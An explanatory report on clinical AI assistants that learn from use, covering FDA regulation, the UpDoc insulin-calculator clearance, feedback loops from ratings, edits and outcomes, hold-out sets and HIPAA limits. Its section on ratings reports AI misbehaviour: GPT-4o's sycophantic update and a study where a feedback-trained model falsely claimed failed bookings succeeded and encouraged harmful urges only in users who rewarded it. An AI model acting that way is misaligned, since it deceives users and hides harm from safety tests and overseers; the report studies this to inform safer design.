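# AI assistants for clinicians that learn from use: safety assurance, accountability for errors and regulation

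## Clinical AI assistants and the ways they change after release

Clinical AI assistants are programs that help doctors, nurses and medical researchers with work that takes reading, writing and judgement. Many of the newer ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A doctor may use one to draft a consultation note, answer a question about a drug interaction, or find the most recent kidney scan in a record of several hundred pages. Some assistants suggest a diagnosis or a dose. Others compare patients' records with the entry criteria of a clinical trial and list the people who might qualify.

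All software changes after release, because makers ship new versions and hospitals adjust settings. Some assistants can also change through use, when a doctor's corrections, ratings or stated preferences shape what the assistant writes next. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI*, explain that this is awkward for regulators because medical device law was developed for products whose safety an assessor could check once, on the assumption that performance would then stay stable.

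How serious an error is depends on the task. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, described a range of uses in a discussion document, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). Generative AI produces new text, images or other content, whereas older medical AI mostly sorts or scores its input. Some of the uses in the document are paperwork, such as clinical documentation and insurance pre-authorisation. A far more demanding use is a chatbot that takes laboratory values, vital signs and a free-text description of the patient and returns a list of possible diagnoses.

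### The parts of an assistant

An AI assistant is built around a model, a mathematical function that turns an input into a prediction. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it makes that prediction. A language model predicts text one fragment at a time. Many makers of medical software adapt a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that usually comes from another company, instead of training one from scratch. In an example from the FDA, the same foundation model could be used in both a tool that looks for tumour tissue in biopsy images and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report.

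An assistant's answer depends on the text the model is given as well as on the model itself. Suppose a doctor asks what dose of a blood thinner to start for a patient. The software searches a library of guidelines and copies the matching passages, a step called retrieval. It takes the patient's age, weight and kidney function from the record. It adds the maker's standing instructions and, if the product has a memory, any notes it has saved about this doctor. All of this goes to the model as one text, the prompt, and the model writes the answer. A new guideline, a reworded instruction or an extra note in the memory can therefore change the suggested dose even when the model's weights stay the same.

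Assistants that monitor patients also have an alert threshold. For example, a program that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, may calculate a patient's risk as 35%. A nurse will then hear an alarm if someone has set the threshold at 30%, but not if it is set at 40%.

### Manufacturers, deployers and regulators

Whether the law treats an assistant as a medical device depends on its purpose. In the United States, software is a device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease, with exceptions for certain functions. The manufacturer is the company legally responsible for the product, and the deployer is the hospital or practice that uses it. The supplier of the foundation model is often neither, and the model on its own is generally not a device.

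Much health software therefore never reaches a device regulator. The FDA regulates only a subset of AI applications in health care, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by sticking to administrative work and to follow-up under established guidelines. In 2024, the glucose-sensor company Dexcom added a generative feature that gives users wellness recommendations and said it did not need to submit the feature to the agency.

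Products that do count as devices are reviewed both before and after they go on sale. In the United States, manufacturers commonly use the 510(k) notification, which requires them to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device. Afterwards the manufacturer must report adverse events and document changes to the design. In August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which sets no policy. According to a law firm's summary, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency wants to know whether it could accept more uncertainty about these devices before sale in return for robust monitoring afterwards. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported in November that the FDA had received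 hundreds of comments but had not yet issued a policy.

### What counts as learning from use

Learning from use means any change in an assistant's behaviour that results from its live interactions with users or patients. The change can come soon after an interaction, as when an assistant rewrites its own memory after each conversation, or much later, as when a manufacturer collects a year of doctors' ratings, retrains the model on them and releases the result as version 2.

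"Locked" and "adaptive" describe whether an assistant changes between releases. A locked system keeps its model and settings until its maker releases a new version. An adaptive system changes its own behaviour, continuously or at intervals, using new data. If a manufacturer uses a year of doctors' ratings to train its next release, its product learns from use but is still locked between releases. Lee and colleagues also use "adaptive" for systems that change through scheduled updates tested and released by the maker, so a claim that a product is adaptive needs checking before anyone relies on it.

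Four questions pin down any particular case: what changes, for whom, how often, and who approves the change.

After release, an assistant's model weights, stored memory, instructions, reference material or alert thresholds may change. Some of these are easier to inspect than others. A clinician can read a saved note and delete it. Retraining blends thousands of corrections into the weights, and nobody can tell from the weights which correction produced which answer. Retraining can also make the model worse at things it did well before, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. A change to a threshold is easy to overlook, even though the threshold itself is easy to read. If nurses dismiss many sepsis alarms and the software responds by raising its threshold from 30% to 40%, a patient with a calculated risk of 35% no longer sets off an alarm, although the model calculates the same risk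 as before.

A change may apply to one user, one hospital or every customer. A narrow change exposes fewer patients, but it also splits one product into many, and a given ward may be using a version that nobody has tested. Troy Tazbaz, then the FDA's head of digital health, raised a related problem for regulators at an industry conference covered in Fierce Biotech's *How will regulators adapt to adaptive AI?*. He asked what the agency should do with a product if the model runs in 20 hospital systems and harms someone in one of them while the other 19 are fine.

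The more often a system changes, the less time there is to check each change. Some systems can update their weights in near real time, while others retrain in batches at set dates. A yearly release leaves months for testing, but if a system changes after every conversation, there is no time for human review, so any check has to be automatic or happen afterwards.

Responsibility for approving a change to the assistant may rest with the regulator, the manufacturer, a hospital committee, the individual user or nobody. A doctor who clicks "remember this" approves only the sentence that goes into the assistant's memory, without seeing how it will affect later answers.

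### Drift, chance and suppliers' updates

An assistant's performance can also change for reasons unrelated to learning, and users will find it hard to tell whether learning caused a change.

Drift is a change in performance over time caused by changes in patients, practice or data, even if the software stays the same. For example, a model may fit the data less well after a hospital buys a new laboratory analyser or the local population ages. Lee and colleagues point to models that predict acute kidney injury, whose calibration drifted in practice. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a risk of 20%, about one in five goes on to have the injury. The usual remedy is to recalibrate the model on recent patients, which is a form of learning from use if it relies on the outcomes of patients for whom the assistant was used. Lee and colleagues also note that developers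 struggle to say when recalibration is routine maintenance and when it is a modification that a regulator should see.

Chance variation in a language model's answers can confuse users. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get two different answers within a minute, even though nothing in the assistant has changed. The glossary in the 2024 FDA document defines a locked model as one that gives the same output each time for the same input and does not change with use. A language model with frozen weights can meet the second condition but fail the first. A single odd answer cannot prove whether an assistant has changed, so manufacturers and hospitals have to ask the same questions many times and compare the spread of answers. If an assistant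 recommends drug A in 70 of 100 runs in March and 40 of 100 in June, something in the system has almost certainly changed, because chance alone would hardly ever produce a gap that large.

An assistant may change after release because its foundation model changes. If the assistant sends its prompts to another company's computers, that company can replace or adjust the model without telling the manufacturer or the hospital. In its August 2026 paper, the FDA treats the manufacturer as responsible for evaluating the finished device, whoever built the model inside it. The FDA also asks, as Covington reports, how manufacturers can detect and respond to suppliers' updates, and names contracts and technical controls as possible means. Since it is asking publicly, the FDA presumably doesn't think manufacturers already have this problem under control.

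### Four cases that test the definition

| Case | What changes | For whom | How often | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A memory stores one doctor's dosing preference | Stored memory | One user | Whenever the doctor states a preference | The doctor, or nobody |
| A guideline library refreshes every night | Reference material | Every user of the library | Daily | The publisher of the guidelines |
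| A supplier silently changes its model | Model weights | Every customer | Irregularly | The supplier |
| Clinicians' edits serve as examples in later prompts | Text in the prompt | One user, one hospital or everyone | After any edit | Often nobody |

An assistant that remembers dosing instructions is learning from use, even though its model weights haven't changed. For example, a doctor might tell the assistant to start patients on half the usual dose of a sedative, with a frail woman of 85 in mind. If the saved note leaves out her age, the assistant may propose the same reduced dose for a man of 40 the following week. The doctor may not remember giving the instruction or know that the software saved it.

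The nightly refresh of the guideline library is an update, and it can be a large one, since a single revised recommendation changes the answer for every patient it covers. It isn't learning from use, because the changes come from the people who write guidelines and would happen even if no doctor used the assistant. The system does learn from use if it also ranks passages by how often clinicians open or accept them, because their behaviour then affects which passages the model receives.

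Whether the silent model change derives from use depends on facts that the manufacturer may not have. The supplier may only have made its model cheaper to run, which has nothing to do with use. But if it trained the new version on customers' conversations, the change does derive from use, possibly by people with no connection to medicine.

Reused edits meet the definition, and they are the easiest of the four to miss. For example, a doctor might delete "possible" from "possible pneumonia" in a draft note. The software stores the draft and the correction, then shows both to the model as an example when a similar note comes up. Language models tend to imitate the examples in their prompts, so later drafts may state pneumonia as a fact. Software that draws only on the doctor's own edits learns a personal style, but if it pools edits across a hospital, one doctor's habit appears in colleagues'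 notes about patients that doctor has never met.

A "locked" label that refers only to the model's weights would not cover changes to the memory, the library or the reused edits, since these leave the weights fixed. In the supplier's case, the label would be false, and the manufacturer might not know. A stricter label that covers all settings as well as the model helps only if it specifies whether stored notes, reference texts and example edits count as settings. A hospital can learn more from the four questions than from the label about whether an assistant will behave next month as it did in testing.

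### What the FDA has authorised

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices held 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Nearly all appear to be locked, but the evidence is thin. Fierce Biotech reported that the agency had not approved any product that could update itself when the count stood at about 950. The list has since grown by about 70%, and the FDA's web page for it, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes no label identifying adaptive devices.

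Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. A handful of generative tools have breakthrough designation, which brings closer attention from the agency during development but does not permit sale. Two of them, one from the company Aidoc and one from a subsidiary of Radiology Partners, interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiologist's report. Some generative products have also entered an FDA pilot that lets companies collect data from real use without the normal authorisation.

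One product seems inconsistent with the spokesperson's statement. On 25 June 2026 UpDoc (2026), a small Californian company, announced FDA clearance for what it called the first software device to use patient-facing large language models (LLMs). The regulatory consultancy Innolitics repeated the claim in the title of its analysis, *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026).

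The FDA cleared UpDoc, which calculates insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes, on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281. The agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database classes it as "Calculator, Drug Dose". A clinician enters the treatment plan: the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by keypad, chat or voice. The software then computes the next dose from the clinician's parameters. Each adjustment changes the dose by at most 20% unless the clinician specifies otherwise. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the software locks and instructs the patient to seek medical attention.

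FDA (2025) published the company's summary with the clearance letter. The summary compares UpDoc with d-Nav, an older insulin calculator that patients operate by keypad, and presents voice and chat mainly as a new way to enter data. UpDoc tested the product's software and security and whether people could use it safely, but ran no clinical tests for the submission. Neither that summary nor FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* contains the term "artificial intelligence" or "language model". The agency approved in advance a set of changes that UpDoc may make later (a predetermined change control plan, or PCCP), on condition that each one preserves "deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose.

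The evidence that the product uses a language model comes from outside these records. UpDoc says it does, and 2024 press reports cited by Innolitics said the company used several models, including GPT-4. Innolitics concedes that the FDA's record identifies no foundation model, and at the time of writing it could not tell whether the June announcement concerned this clearance or a later one. The law firm Steptoe links the announcement to the December clearance and explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm sets the dose.

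On that reading, the spokesperson and the company can both be right. The FDA's 2024 document reserves the term "GenAI-enabled device" for products in which generative methods are integral to the output or functionality. A model that collects glucose readings for a conventional calculator arguably does not meet that definition. The point is open to dispute, because patients can also receive their dosing instructions through the conversation, and the agency's two documents on the clearance do not discuss it. The documents establish that the FDA cleared an insulin calculator with a conversational front end, but not that it evaluated a language model as a clinical decision-maker, so they do not support headlines about a first cleared AI agent.

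The FDA's list of AI devices cannot settle the matter. Staff compile it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in a device's public summary or classification, and the agency says the list is not comprehensive. UpDoc's summaries contain no such terms. The agency has said it will explore ways to tag devices built on foundation models, and it encourages manufacturers to include this information in their summaries.

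Errors in the conversation can still lead to a wrong dose, even though the calculator is fixed. If a patient says "eighty" and the software records 180, the calculator will correctly compute a dose from the wrong number. Innolitics therefore places the main risk in whether the model extracts the right facts and passes them to the right place. The public record does not include the model version or prompt, and none of the change categories in UpDoc's plan mentions a language model. An outsider could not tell from these documents whether the conversation still runs on the same model as in December 2025.

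## Why clinicians' feedback and patients' outcomes can teach an assistant the wrong thing

Hardly any authorised medical AI learns from use, and some researchers regard that as a missed opportunity. They argue that a fixed model falls behind because medical practice differs between places and changes over time. In their view, everyday use provides corrections, through doctors' fixes to the assistant's mistakes and through patients' outcomes, and a model that learns from them will improve care. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* proposes such a model, a "learning prediction system" that would keep improving itself in real time.

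Clinical practice varies from place to place. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine ophthalmologists to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, some by editing drafts from a language model. The drafts were mostly accurate, and much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice and patients' expectations. Practice also changes over time. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a European urology guideline that in 2024 recommended considering the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan. The 2025 edition dropped the recommendation after the drug's FDA-approved use in urothelial cancer was withdrawn.

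Whether a fixed model falls behind depends on the model. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight language models on questions drawn from systematic reviews, including 512 on which the medical consensus had changed, and found that all eight relied on outdated knowledge. The evidence on risk scores is mixed. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a model of kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation that overestimated risk when its developers left it unchanged for six years. Retraining it once and recalibrating it twice gave better results. But in *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections*, the original, retrained and incrementally updated models all performed about equally well a year later. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent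 suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* warns that a flexible refit may even perform worse than an older score if the new data contain too few events.

An out-of-date model doesn't necessarily need to learn from its users. If a guideline changes, the manufacturer can replace the old text in the reference library. Learning from use is most valuable for things that no guideline records, such as a hospital's habits, its mix of patients and the assistant's own recurring mistakes. That learning helps only if users' corrections are right.

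### Ratings reward agreement

A thumbs-up records that someone liked an answer when they read it. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia may well prefer an assistant that agrees over one that asks about heart failure, and doctors usually give the rating long before anyone knows which diagnosis was right.

OpenAI ran into this problem with ChatGPT in April 2025. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which it scores a model's answers with several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began a full rollback on 28 April, which took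 about 24 hours.

The ratings were probably only part of the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. Together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

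The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had gone into training. A hospital that trained an assistant on doctors' ratings and then judged the update by doctors' ratings would make the same mistake.

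In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how far the effect can go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users. They collected conversations with thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels, trained the model towards the praised answers and away from the others, and then repeated the process with the new model.

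In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another scenario, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, and only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging those urges. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in the conversation and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else proper advice.

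Standard safeguards did not reliably help. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy scenario, though it improved scores on safety tests. Filtering out harmful conversations with a second model stopped the false claims about bookings, but the trained model then steered users away from booking, which is harder to spot. General tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. They showed none when only 2% of users rewarded bad answers, because an average over all users hides what happens to a few of them.

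The users were simulated, the researchers chose scenarios where they expected trouble, and the models were small by today's standards (the largest had 27 billion parameters). Doctors may also be harder to flatter than the gullible characters in the therapy scenario. The booking result is more worrying for medicine because it can happen with any user who can't see what the software did. A doctor who rates an assistant for "sending" a referral but can't check that it went is in the same position.

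### Accepted suggestions are not always correct

Software can also record whether a clinician accepts a suggestion, with no extra effort from anyone. But clinicians sometimes accept suggestions without checking them carefully, because they are busy or because of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine. This makes acceptance less reliable as evidence that a suggestion was good.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examines routine care at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where clinicians could ask a language model for advice from within the patient's record. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115. The clinicians fully adopted this advice in 25 cases, partly adopted it in 42 and ignored it in 48. The reviewers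 found no resulting harm to patients.

A system that learned from acceptance would therefore have counted up to 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations as successes. It would also have misjudged many good ones. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of consultations, but in 62% the clinician changed nothing in response. Some of those records needed no change, and in other cases the clinician may have been too busy or unconvinced. The click data don't show which reason applied, so software that treated every unused suggestion as a mistake would learn to stop making sound ones.

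### Edits contain facts the model never had

Edits look more informative, because the doctor supplies a better version as well as a verdict. Abridge, which sells software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, has a large collection of these edits. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) used 30,000 of the company's consultations, from more than 50 specialties, to study what clinicians change. Most of the researchers work for Abridge or did the research as interns there, so they have an interest in showing that edits are useful for training.

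By one estimate, over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one addition that the model's input did not support. These additions may still be correct. Suppose a laboratory phones a doctor after a consultation and the doctor adds "potassium 5.9" to the draft. The edit is correct, but the result isn't in the recording. If the manufacturer trains the model to produce the edited note from the recording, the model learns to write down laboratory results it has never received.

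Real edits are not public, so the researchers built an artificial set to test this. They took 5,821 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of critical care records, and had three small open models summarise each hospital stay. GPT-5.5 then revised each summary to match the one a clinician had written. When the researchers trained the models on these revised summaries, all three covered more of what clinicians had included but became less accurate. On a five-point scale, accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 for Qwen-2.5-7B, from 2.92 to 1.95 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 2.32 to 2.14 for Gemma-3-4B.

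Results improved when the researchers first used GPT-5.5 to find and undo edits that the patient's earlier notes did not support. Models trained on the remaining edits kept much of the gain in coverage with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions. In 80% of cases, they judged the original model's summary better supported by the record than the summary from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained without the unsupported edits did as well as the original or better in 90% of cases.

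This is encouraging evidence that clinicians' corrections can improve a language model, but the edits were partly synthetic, ten admissions is a small sample and nobody used the retrained models to care for patients. The filter also makes mistakes. In the check on Gemma's summaries, it agreed with clinicians 78% of the time about whether the record supported an edit.

Filtering out stylistic edits is harder still. Many edits express a personal preference, such as bullet points over paragraphs or "y.o." over "year old", which a shared assistant should not learn. The filter's classification of edits as personal or not matched the experts' only 52% of the time, and the experts were unanimous on only 64% of the edits. Some edits are ambiguous. A doctor who deletes "possible" before a diagnosis may prefer brevity or may be certain of the diagnosis.

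### Outcomes depend on the treatment the assistant prompted

Patients' outcomes can teach an assistant the wrong thing because they depend on treatment, and a useful assistant changes treatment. This applies even to outcomes such as kidney failure, which seem the most trustworthy signal because they do not depend on anyone's opinion.

Suppose a model correctly estimates that a group of similar hospital patients each have a 40% risk of deteriorating if nobody intervenes. The hospital has set the software to alert staff when the estimate is above 30%, so all these patients get early treatment, which halves the rate of deterioration to 20%. The manufacturer then retrains the model on the new records, and its estimate for such patients falls to 20%. That is below the threshold, so the alerts stop, staff no longer treat these patients early and the rate returns to 40%.

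| Period | Model's estimate | Alert | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | None | No | 400 of 1,000 |
| First model in use | 40% | Yes | 200 of 1,000 |
| After retraining | 20% | No | 400 of 1,000 |
| After a second retraining | 40% | Yes | 200 of 1,000 |

The retrained model accurately predicts what happens to patients *who get an alert*, but the hospital uses it to decide who needs one. Mixing in older records helps, but not enough. With equal numbers of old and new patients, the model's estimate is 30%, which is still not above the threshold. The example assumes that every alert leads to treatment and that staff would miss these patients without one. In a real hospital the swings would be smaller and therefore harder to notice.

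The loop can mislead a hospital even if nobody retrains the model. The first model predicted a 40% risk of deterioration, but only 20% of patients deteriorated, so it appears to overestimate risk. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a model whose true accuracy stayed constant. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the data understated by about 65% the share of alerts that were correct. A hospital that relied on such figures might switch off an alert that looked inaccurate because treatment had prevented the predicted deterioration.

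A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital withholds ECMO from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, and a model predicts 9% for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. They don't get ECMO, and they die. After the model is retrained on these deaths, it predicts 0%. Even if ECMO improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will never see this in its records, because no such patient receives it.

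In the best-known numerical study, published in October 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York, the University of Michigan and elsewhere simulated the use of risk models on 130,000 critical care admissions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly does not flag, so the loss means more false alarms.

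One model can also spoil the data for another. The researchers simulated a hospital that first used a model to predict kidney injury and later built a new one to predict death. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the records included patients who had warning signs but survived, and the new model's specificity fell by 8% to 15%. When the hospital introduced both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

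Those figures came from a simulation, but the same conditions exist in Scotland. General practitioners there can look up a score called SPARRA, in use since 2006, which estimates a resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, trained a new version on records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already act on the old one. If a doctor saw a high score and prevented an admission, the new version would learn that such a patient was at low risk. The researchers did not measure how often this happened. They suggested showing doctors the higher of the two scores, although this makes the predictions slightly less accurate.

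In the example above, that rule would keep the estimate at 40% and the alerts would continue. But if a group's risk really falls, for instance because of a new vaccine, the old score would keep the estimate too high, and this problem would grow with time. Liley and colleagues also found that a fixed model stayed accurate when they tested it on dates up to three years after training, so leaving a good model unchanged is a serious option.

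### Ways to break the loop, and what they cost

The natural first step is to record which patients received treatment because of a prediction. Vaid called for hospitals to do this promptly, according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*. The burden on patients is small beyond some extra data collection, but staff must document why they acted. This can be difficult. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, point out that nobody can specify how far a risk score influenced a surgeon's decision to operate.

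Even perfect records alone would not solve the problem. Suppose staff treat 800 of the 1,000 patients and leave 200 who look well, of whom 10% deteriorate. If the manufacturer trains only on the untreated patients, the model learns a risk of 10%, which is further from the truth than before. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) rejects this approach for a similar reason. Ansari and colleagues warn that giving the model treatment as an extra input can also mislead it. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so the model may learn that treatment is a sign of danger.

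A hospital can get cleaner data by withholding alerts for a randomly chosen group of patients, called a hold-out set. Doctors can still examine and treat these patients, but without the model's estimate. The manufacturer then retrains the model only on this group. In the example, if the hospital withholds alerts for 100 of the 1,000 patients, about 40 of those 100 deteriorate, and the model relearns the correct risk.

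In a hold-out set of 100 patients, about 20 would deteriorate who would not have done so with an alert. From a sample that small, the hospital could conclude only that the true risk lies between 30% and 50%. Narrowing the range to between 35% and 45% would take about 370 patients, with about 74 avoidable deteriorations. The same harm would recur at every update. Naive retraining would be worse, at 200 avoidable deteriorations per 1,000 patients, but keeping the old model would cause none as long as the underlying risk has not changed. A hold-out set therefore makes sense only if there is good reason to think that the old model is becoming inaccurate.

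Chislett and colleagues favour hold-out sets but concede that these sets sacrifice some patients' interests for everyone else's. Choosing the hold-out patients at random without asking them gives the best data but denies them a choice. Withholding the model from whole hospitals or districts lets each doctor treat all their patients alike, but makes patients' care depend on where they live. Asking for volunteers respects autonomy, but volunteers differ from other patients, and the model may end up less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. Some risks are also too serious to ask anyone to accept. Withholding a score that helps a family doctor plan next year's check-ups seems defensible, but withholding a sepsis alert is much harder to justify, particularly once staff rely on it.

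Causal modelling avoids withholding anything. Analysts estimate how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and add them back. The formula from Ansari and colleagues for the share of alerted patients who would have deteriorated without the alerts is

untreated rate = observed rate − (effect of the alerts on all patients ÷ share of patients with an alert).

Suppose the 1,000 patients belong to a hospital population of 10,000, so 10% of patients get an alert. The alerts prevent 200 deteriorations, which lowers the overall rate by 2 percentage points. The untreated rate is then 20% − (−2% ÷ 10%), or 40%, which is correct. In the researchers' simulations, the method's estimates were close to the true performance.

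But the answer depends on an accurate estimate of what the treatment achieved. If the analysts credit the alerts with preventing 100 deteriorations when the true number is 200, the formula gives 30% and the alerts stop. An accurate estimate must account for every factor that influences both who gets treated and who deteriorates, and no test can confirm that it does. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient, so it does not fit an assistant that gives free-text advice throughout a hospital stay. Ethically, it replaces a known risk to a few patients with a hidden risk to all of them. The best evidence about a treatment's effect usually comes from a randomised trial, which again requires deciding who goes without the treatment.

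### Signals that software can check

Some feedback doesn't depend on opinion or treatment. Hippocratic AI sells Polaris, an agent that talks to patients by phone about matters such as medication, test results and appointments. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved Polaris with signals from more than 115 million live interactions and 500,000 test calls by clinicians. Its authors work for the company and have an obvious interest in the result.

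One of these signals is whether the scheduling system confirms that an appointment exists. This check prevents the agent from getting credit for a booking it only claims to have made, the loophole that Williams and colleagues' model exploited. Other signals include times when the agent had to ask a patient to repeat something, and whether it was right to pass a call to a human.

Hippocratic AI reports errors about medications in 0.01% of cases for its full system, 3.1% for its main model alone and 10.9% for GPT-4o. For appointment booking, the figures are 0.1%, 13.7% and 23.1%. These comparisons are of little help in judging the value of learning from use. In the full system, more than thirty other models supervise the main one, so the difference between the full system and the main model alone reflects the extra checking. GPT-4o is a different and older model from another company. To isolate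 the effect of learning, Hippocratic AI would have to compare the same agent with and without training on signals from live calls.

The approach still looks promising for clerical work, where another computer system often holds the right answer. A diagnosis is rarely confirmed so clearly, and doctors usually order confirmatory tests, such as biopsies, only for patients they are already worried about.

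### Forgetting and corrupted feedback

Even accurate feedback can damage a model through catastrophic forgetting, because new training changes the same weights that hold its old skills. If a manufacturer retrains an assistant on a year of corrections from heart specialists, its answers about doses for children may get worse while its cardiology scores go up, because nothing in those corrections preserves its earlier training on children's doses. A model can lose the effects of its safety training in the same way.

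To keep a model from losing old skills when it is retrained, developers usually mix older examples into the new training data, or freeze the original weights and train a small add-on. Neither method guarantees that every old skill survives, and a manufacturer will find a loss only if it tests for it. Training on accepted drafts can do more gradual damage. If doctors sign most notes unchanged and the manufacturer trains on them, the model learns largely from its own writing. According to ACP Internist, the editorial published with Vaid's study warned that language models collapse when developers repeatedly train them on their own output.

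Some users may also deliberately give false feedback. Williams and colleagues list deliberate steering by users as one reason ratings can mislead, and note that users could, even by accident, train a model to behave harmfully only for people with a particular profile. Someone with a commercial interest might reward a clinical assistant for answers that favour one product. Innocent causes are probably more common, such as a faulty template that inserts the same wrong phrase into thousands of notes.

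Manufacturers can verify who gives feedback, limit the influence of any one account and look for sudden changes in what users reward. But a filter that discards unusual feedback will sometimes discard feedback from the one specialist who has noticed a real mistake.

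## Patient records, consent and assistants used in clinical research

Almost everything an assistant could learn from, whether a corrected note or a case of kidney failure, is part of a patient's medical record. The supplier usually has the record because a hospital hired it for a particular job, such as drafting notes. Using the record to improve the product is a different purpose, and patients have begun to object. Van Alstin (2026), in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reports a class action against Dayton Children's Hospital over its use of Abridge's note-drafting software. The suit alleges that the hospital let Abridge take recordings of patients' conversations offsite and use them to improve its products.

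### What suppliers may do with patient records

In the United States, the main privacy law for medical records is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Under HIPAA, a supplier that handles identifiable records for a hospital is the hospital's "business associate". According to *Business Associates*, guidance from the US health department, a hospital may share records with such a supplier only to get help with its own functions. The supplier may not use the records for its own purposes, except as needed for its "proper management and administration". A written contract must set out the permitted uses.

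Retraining an assistant can serve both the hospital and the supplier. Suppose an assistant keeps leaving allergies out of its notes. The supplier serves the hospital when it uses the hospital's edits to fix that hospital's copy. If it also uses the edits to improve the version it sells to 200 other hospitals, it is serving its own business as well. *From Algorithm to Exam Room*, an article in a New York health law journal, warns that training a commercial model may not be a permitted use under HIPAA.

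Pooling records from several hospitals does not solve the problem. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) lets a contract permit "data aggregation", which the law firm Morgan Lewis lists in *Feeding the Machine* (2026) as one of four routes for using patient data in AI tools. But the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires the analyses to relate to those hospitals' own operations. Comparing their false-alarm rates easily meets that requirement, but developing a new product for other customers probably doesn't. Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026) also advises hospitals not to let anyone train general-purpose models on protected patient data.

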